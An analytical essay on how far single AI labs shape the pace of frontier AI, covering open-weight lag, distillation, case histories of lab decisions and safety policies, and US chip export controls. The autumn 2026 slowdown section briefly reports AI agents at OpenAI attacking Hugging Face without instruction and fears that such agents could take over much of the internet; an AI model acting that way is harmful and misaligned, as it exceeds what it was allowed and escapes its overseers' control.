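The rise from three to four months is weak evidence that the gap widened. Epoch's October 2025 estimate used a different method from its later day-by-day comparison. For each score, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual gaps varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

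Raschka's figure of 93 days shows how much a lag depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The cyber figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One reason to take the longer cyber lags seriously is that general scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at raising the public scores.

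The relevant lag depends on who drops out. If one closed lab stopped, the most likely substitute would be another closed lab, and the short leads on the ECI suggest that it would usually be close behind. If every closed lab stopped, the world would depend on open-weight developers, who are months behind and would also lose the models they now learn from.

### How followers close the gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete. This gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so a discovery that makes everyone's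 training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

A follower could overtake the leader only by inventing better methods. DeepSeek has found ways to train and run models cheaply, and a lab with few chips has good reason to try risky, unusual ideas that might save computing power. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and labs use more of it on experiments than on anything else. Some discoveries, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), also help more in larger training runs. Rich labs can also afford the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch therefore thinks rich labs are more likely than poorer ones to innovate faster.

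Reproducing a method is easier than inventing it, because knowledge spills over from one lab to another. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring 80 per cent on one standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.

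Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would improve in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not saved them most of the cost of research. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those that publish their models.

Training on a rival's outputs seems to help followers most. A lab asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens (short pieces of text) to transfer much of the ability of its R1 model to smaller models, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

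The savings from distillation can be very large on one test but much smaller across many. Smaller distilled models also perform worse. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, its 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 62 per cent, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34 per cent. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to do its own training by trial and error. The leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers.

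Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If distillation made each chip four times as effective, a tenfold gap in computing power would shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch expects much less from the other two routes, so it thinks labs with a tenth of the computing power probably can't catch up, though a large algorithmic breakthrough might change this.

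Two of these three routes depend on the leader. Without it, followers would have no new method to copy and no better model to train on, leaving them only the route on which Epoch thinks they are weakest.

### How rivals reproduced reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a type of model that learns through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months, and DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after the preview. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

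Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24, 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. But Epoch repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, the gap between the release dates is much longer than the time Anthropic took to learn the technique, though it may not yet have had a model as good as o1. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real gap longer than two weeks.

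It seems unlikely that reasoning models would have arrived many years later without OpenAI. Cloutier and colleagues write that by the middle of 2024, every major lab was publishing research on having models use more computing power while answering, so rivals were already exploring related ideas. But a lab exploring an idea may hesitate to spend heavily on it, and OpenAI's release showed that the investment would pay off.

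Epoch calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because several runners ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did so in 1954. A rumour alone can have the same effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity (a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast) in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said it started work on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. It used about 10,000 AI agents and announced the proof a week later.

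Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that they had solved several closely related problems. According to TNW, OpenAI disputes one participant's account of private conversations before the announcements. But OpenAI itself says that news of other people's success prompted its effort. The 12-hour gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would have produced its proof that week if nobody else had been working on such problems.

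### Why the lag differs from the delay

Suppose a leader releases a model that uses a new method on January 1. Its rival needs one month to reconstruct the method and three months to train a model, so it catches up on May 1, a lag of four months. If the leader had never existed, the rival would have had to find the method through its own research before starting the same three months of training.

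| Research the rival still needed on January 1 | Observed lag | Delay if the leader had never existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |
| 5 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 15 months |

The lag is four months in every row, so measuring it can't show which row is true. The delay exceeds the lag by the research time the rival saves by learning from the leader. It may be longer still if the leader had never existed, since the rival would also have learned nothing from it in earlier years. The delay is shorter if the leader stops today, because its rivals keep what they have already learned.

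The delay could also be shorter than the lag, if the rival would have taken over the leader's researchers and chips.

Release dates introduce a separate error, because they do not show when a lab finished a model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a rival finishes a comparable model one month after the leader releases one, then tests it for three months before release, the public sees a lag of four months. Yet without the leader, a company would still have had the capability only one month after the leader's release date. This error makes each lab look less replaceable than it is.

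But leaders hold models back too. In general,

lag between finished models = public lag + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its model

The lag between public releases is accurate if both labs wait equally long to release a model after training it, but it understates how far behind the follower is if the leader waits longer. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in the middle of February 2026, 114 days before Fable's release. If an open-weight developer released its own model two weeks after training and appeared to be four months behind, it would actually be more than seven months behind. Epoch and Raschka warn that private models may be ahead of public ones.

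Public dates could therefore make the gap between two closed labs look too long or too short. They probably understate the gap between a closed lab and an open-weight developer that publishes quickly.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, two closed labs released proofs written by their internal AI systems of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since 1979. Anthropic released its proof first, and OpenAI released its own later that day.

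The conjecture concerns two similar calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On larger grids, both combine products made by taking one number from each row and column, but the permanent adds all the products while the determinant subtracts half of them. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the determinant can be computed in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the grid. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed that quickly with additions and multiplications.

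Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

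The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its proof of the algebraic version of P≠NP 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic. That left OpenAI very little time to copy Anthropic's proof. OpenAI's Lean version is also about 440,000 lines long, compared with Anthropic's 73,000, and it proves a weaker bound, whereas a lab that had copied the argument would probably have kept the stronger one. OpenAI almost certainly had most or all of its proof already, though Anthropic's release may have prompted it to publish that day.

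It is harder to tell whether the main ideas were independent. 新智元 says that the companies took different routes. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) says that the proofs share some ideas and differ at several key steps. Aaronson, who stressed that he had understood little of the proofs so far, thought the techniques looked similar, since both compress a computation in an intricate way and finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. Two systems that had learned from the same mathematical literature could have arrived at this combination separately. Researchers at one company could also have heard what the other was trying, and the release times don't rule that out.

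The companies probably both chose VP ≠ VNP because they were looking for famous problems that their newest models might solve, and it was an obvious candidate. They had already announced refutations of another well-known conjecture in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on the same day in October, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

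Teams can be replaceable even when their work has a common cause. In July 2026, two teams posted solutions to the same quantum encryption problem on the same day, as UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports. A researcher on each team had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, according to Scientific American. Neither team seems to have relied on the other, so each was replaceable, though the AI model they both used may have been much harder to replace.

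Each company used its own model to work on VP ≠ VNP, so the two were more independent than the encryption teams. If OpenAI was not responding to news of Anthropic's work, Anthropic probably brought the result forward by only hours, or perhaps by days if OpenAI hurried to publish. Mathematicians would at first have had only the weaker bound without Anthropic's work. The problem had been open for 47 years, and it might have stayed open much longer if neither company had worked on it.

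Near-ties like this one attract attention, but they are only part of the record. Aaronson also mentions that Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, a few days earlier, and he names no matching proof from OpenAI.

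## Case histories of decisions by single labs

Release dates show how far apart two labs are, but not whether one lab's decision changed what the other did. Following a single decision closely, and comparing what rivals did afterwards with what they had already planned, can help show this. A well-documented case can establish that one lab's choice led another to change course, though it can't show how often this happens, because people remember the releases that prompted a reaction and forget the ones that rivals ignored. A guess about what would have happened otherwise is easier to defend when a rival had a similar product ready.

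### The withheld chatbots of 2022

In the first half of 2022, three companies had language models that could have become popular chatbots. OpenAI finished training a model in its GPT-3.5 series early in the year. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring. Google had LaMDA, which became famous in June when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said he thought it was sentient.

Anthropic and Google both held back chatbots they had developed. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. It also left most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up AI progress. Google's reasons had more to do with its reputation. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that Google had held its chatbot back because it still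 had many problems and people would not have accepted such a product from Google. He gave a similar account in April 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Google's management declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to speed up AI development, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, which cites the New York Times. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had released Claude a week before Bard. The company said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed, so other companies' releases had removed its reason for waiting.

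Since three labs had the technology at about the same time, OpenAI probably had little effect on when a chatbot like ChatGPT became possible, but its decision to release one mattered more. Pichai thinks that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, Google would have been ready at about the time it released Bard, and OpenAI brought the first mass-market chatbot forward by roughly four months. The delay without OpenAI could have been longer, because Pichai has an interest in saying that Google was close behind, and a company that worries about its reputation can keep postponing a launch. But Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot already, so a delay of several years seems unlikely.

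ChatGPT also changed what Google was willing to release. Pichai says he was excited by the launch because he knew "the window had shifted". Once millions of people were happily using a chatbot that gave false answers, Google risked less by offering one too. Bard was still not ready. Its first advertisement contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In the same period, Google merged its two main AI groups and began work on Gemini. Those decisions may have moved up the release of later models by more than ChatGPT moved up Bard's, but nobody has measured by how much.

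Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in May 2022 delayed the commercial race by about seven months at most. That estimate assumes the public would have reacted to Claude as it later did to ChatGPT. A release by a less well-known company might have attracted less attention, in which case the delay was shorter. The safety research counts as a benefit of waiting only if a launch would have distracted the researchers, which might well have happened at a small company.

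The delay ended as soon as OpenAI made a different choice. Any one of the three labs could start the race, so postponing it further required all of them to wait. Google also could not stop its former employees from releasing a chatbot. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped build LaMDA, left in 2021 after failing to persuade the company to release one, and their start-up, Character.AI, opened its own to the public more than two months before ChatGPT.

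Anthropic's caution about having the most capable model did not last either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the allegation that Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

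### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and the other four removed Altman. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was pivotal among those four because the board would have split three to three if he had sided with Altman.

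By Monday, Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

If the board had refused to reinstate Sam Altman, a large part of the staff would most plausibly have moved to Microsoft, which already ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that his company could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. The move might have delayed the work by weeks or months while people changed employers and rebuilt their tools. Even if all of OpenAI's work had stopped for good, Claude 3 Opus would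 probably still have overtaken GPT-4 about 15 weeks after Altman's dismissal, as it did.

Ownership of the work would have changed much more than its timing. A nonprofit board with a stated duty to humanity controlled OpenAI, whereas Microsoft answers to its shareholders. If a board closes a lab because it thinks the work is dangerous, the researchers may continue it for an owner with fewer restrictions.

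But a threat to leave is weaker evidence than an actual move. Each employee risked little by signing the letter, and the crisis had endangered a planned share sale, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, from which many of them stood to gain. If they had left, some would have gone to Google or Anthropic or founded their own companies, and a scattered team would have lost more time.

The crisis showed that Altman was very hard to remove. The board could fill his post, and named two interim chief executives in three days, but it could not persuade the staff to work for anyone else. This doesn't show that OpenAI's models would have been worse or released later under another leader, and his five-day absence was too short to test that.

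Later departures are a better test of how much OpenAI depended on particular people. In 2024 Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike and John Schulman, two other senior researchers, went to Anthropic. OpenAI still released o1-preview that September and was ahead of its competitors for the next six months. This is only partial evidence that it could do without them, because the research behind o1 had begun while they were there.

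The effect on safety work was easier to see. Sutskever and Leike had led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved it when they left. Their expertise stayed in the field. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Leike among Anthropic's prominent signatories of the July 2026 staff letter, and Schulman as chief scientist of another start-up, Thinking Machines.

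### DeepSeek R1 and openness

On January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It also published a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek could have kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

The clearest reaction came from Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would release its next model, ERNIE 4.5, with open weights, and it did so in June. Epoch AI reports that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive and that several other Chinese labs also became more open after R1. Baidu's decision is unusually good evidence of influence because the company reversed a public position and named the rival that prompted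 the change.

OpenAI's reaction is harder to interpret. Eleven days after R1's release, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he added that changing this was not its highest priority. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight large language models, its first since GPT-2. By then it faced competition from many open Chinese models, so R1 may have been only one of several reasons for the release.

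Open-weight models would have existed even if DeepSeek had kept R1 private. Meta had published a model in 2024 that matched the best closed ones for a time, and Alibaba had been releasing its Qwen models since 2023. Companies that are behind also have good commercial reasons to give a model away, since they gain users and outside help and lose only sales they might not have made anyway. By releasing R1, DeepSeek showed that a lab could publish a model close to the frontier and become more famous than it would have by charging for access, but another Chinese lab might well have set that example within a year or so.

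Policies on openness can also change back. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that open models were the way forward. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, but added that the company now intended to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba also seemed to be moving towards closed releases. DeepSeek's influence on its competitors' policies may therefore fade as their commercial positions change, although the weights they published in the meantime will stay in circulation.

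### The race to the top

Baidu's policy change was a side effect of DeepSeek's success, but Anthropic tries to influence its rivals deliberately. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and argues that the company makes everyone's AI safer by building its own carefully. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff and customers gives rivals a reason to match its practices. He stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

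Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

This is a believable account of how a practice could spread, but it comes from the person with the most to gain from it, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks a candidate may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other company to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

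Amodei admits a conflict in the strategy, since a leading company can pull its rivals further towards good practice but also speeds them up by being ahead. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to lead, particularly since he considers its safety standards far too low to justify speeding up its rivals. Nobody has measured how much more closely rivals copy a leader than a close second, or how much faster they go as a result, and settling the matter would require knowing both.

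The best-documented example of copying is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. It set out capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need before its models reached them. Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. OpenAI's followed after three months, but Google DeepMind's took eight, which is slightly longer than a few. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted such frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Some companies also began using classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests about biological weapons, much as Anthropic had.

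Anthropic was one of several influences on these companies. The evaluation group now called METR helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and urged every lab to adopt one. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Without Anthropic, governments would probably have obtained similar commitments, though perhaps later and with vaguer conditions. Its influence is easiest to see in the policies' use of named capability thresholds that trigger particular safeguards.

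That influence now has some legal protection. California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for these rules. A developer in California can't drop its framework even if Anthropic stops supporting the idea. But the developer still has considerable freedom over how strict to make it.

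### How Anthropic loosened its own policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

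Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives a fuller explanation. The overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others went on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Vitalik Buterin's objection applies here, since rivals may read the change as a sign that Anthropic will keep going, and plan accordingly.

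Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for changing its policy. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some of the security it had hoped for was also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. A company with no competitors would have faced the same difficulties, but it could have waited while it solved them.

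The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, broadened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Six months later, OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion independently, but either way the exception, like the safeguards before it, appeared in one lab's framework and then in another's.

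The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular reports on risk, and set nonbinding public safety goals. Other promises depend on what competitors do. The first two promises in the table concern models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI.

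| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
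| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise will rarely apply if leads remain as short as they have been, with the typical top model overtaken in about seven weeks. The second lapses if even one competitor with such a model can't show that it is safe, so whether Anthropic is bound depends on the least careful lab. The third is the most likely to matter, but it covers only safeguards that are easy to adopt, and it requires no delay.

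Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more favourable after studying it. They thought Anthropic probably would not have kept its promise to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that it would break. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives the company credit for dropping its commitments openly, though he thinks little remains except its own judgement of which arguments are reasonable. Williams and Freund's main fear about other companies was that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports, but the two named no company that had done so.

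These cases suggest that labs copy safety practices when doing so is only a small burden. Anthropic says it could adopt its current safeguards alone without an unreasonable burden, and these are among the measures that spread. The promise to stop training would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic abandoned it before having to act on it. The race to the top seems strong enough to spread documents and filters, but not to make a lab give up its competitive position.

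### Anthropic's slowdown in autumn 2026

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI systems had begun to contribute much more to building their successors, and AI agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Anthropic had reported similar but less severe incidents. He promised to admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the same access as employees.

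Rivals responded within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12, and Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

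The essay clearly determined when these three statements appeared, but it is less clear that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI had already endorsed the staff letter in July, though that letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had also said by then that OpenAI had partly halted its work to deal with misbehaving models. On the Friday before the essay came out, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The Hugging Face attack and pressure from Congress before the November elections affected all the companies, which might have called for a slowdown within weeks whoever had spoken first.

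Musk seems the most likely to have really changed his position. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz noted that his company was conspicuously missing from the July letter. But agreeing with an essay commits him to almost nothing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes for its own benefit.

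According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to the outside evaluation he had promised. This would be a quick success for the race to the top if the signatories carried it out, although the White House may already have had the idea.

The November measures went further. On top of the training delay and the 14-day wait, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In February the company had dropped its promise to pause but kept the option, and in April it had added a sentence to the RSP saying that it might pause even when none of its conditional promises applied.

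Without the delay, Anthropic would most plausibly have started training in November, and dangerous capabilities would have arrived a few days sooner. The delay can have a larger effect only if other companies change their plans in response. Anthropic announced it only on November 30, so it is too early to know whether they will.

Rivals may also doubt that Anthropic slowed down. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that the company might have just finished training a set of models and be using its computing power to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause persuades a rival to stop only if the rival can verify it, so the outside evaluators may increase Anthropic's influence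 more than the six-week pause itself does.

Amodei wrote in September that even if American companies all agreed to slow down, they could do so only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar debate. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

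In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving these decisions to Amodei at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks that in practice the proposals would let the industry regulate itself.

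The history of the RSP supports Karpf's point about revision. His point about benefit is harder to judge. Amodei asks governments to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which he would do whether he wanted to prove that safe practices are affordable or to burden his competitors. A rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of his motives. The proposed 60- to 90-day wait might be one, because it would probably fall hardest on whichever company is ahead, and Karpf himself describes Anthropic as winning the race.

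Karpf's most specific objection is to the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks listen to them because of the threat of heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who sit beside far better-paid Anthropic employees will be tempted to apply for jobs there, and that the relationship will resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators and its rivals can refuse to admit any.

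## What one government can change: chip export controls

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary, but no company can exempt itself from a law. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted which AI chips Chinese developers can buy and which machines Chinese factories can use to make chips. These controls are the clearest test so far of how much one government can change who builds advanced AI and when.

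### Why one government can restrict the supply

Labs train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all of this memory. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

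AI labs are months apart in capability, but replacing ASML would take a competitor many years. A government that can stop ASML, TSMC or the memory makers from selling to a country can therefore cut off supplies that no competitor can soon replace. The United States can do this partly because its rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology. It still needs allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

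The controls could also help American labs directly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025. When chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell in China go to other customers, often American ones. The controls may therefore lead to a new capability first appearing slightly sooner, even as they delay China in developing it.

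### Four years of rules

The United States introduced the first controls in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs them, later explained that they were meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for China that stayed just within the limits, and DeepSeek used it to train the model underlying R1.

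Several later rules closed gaps like this one. In October 2023 the government changed the performance thresholds. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory. That month it also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* reports.

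Policy then became less consistent. Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and began reviewing applications case by case, subject to a volume cap and a 25 per cent tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Eight months later the licensed chips were still not being shipped, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), so the change had done little for Chinese labs by then.

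Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt from this second requirement if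 the exporters file reports.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reaching data centres used by Chinese AI companies during the delay in replacing the Diffusion Rule. The report also shows that agencies within one government can have different aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion, but that the Commerce Department, which had the final say, did not. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule themselves.

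### How many chips China has

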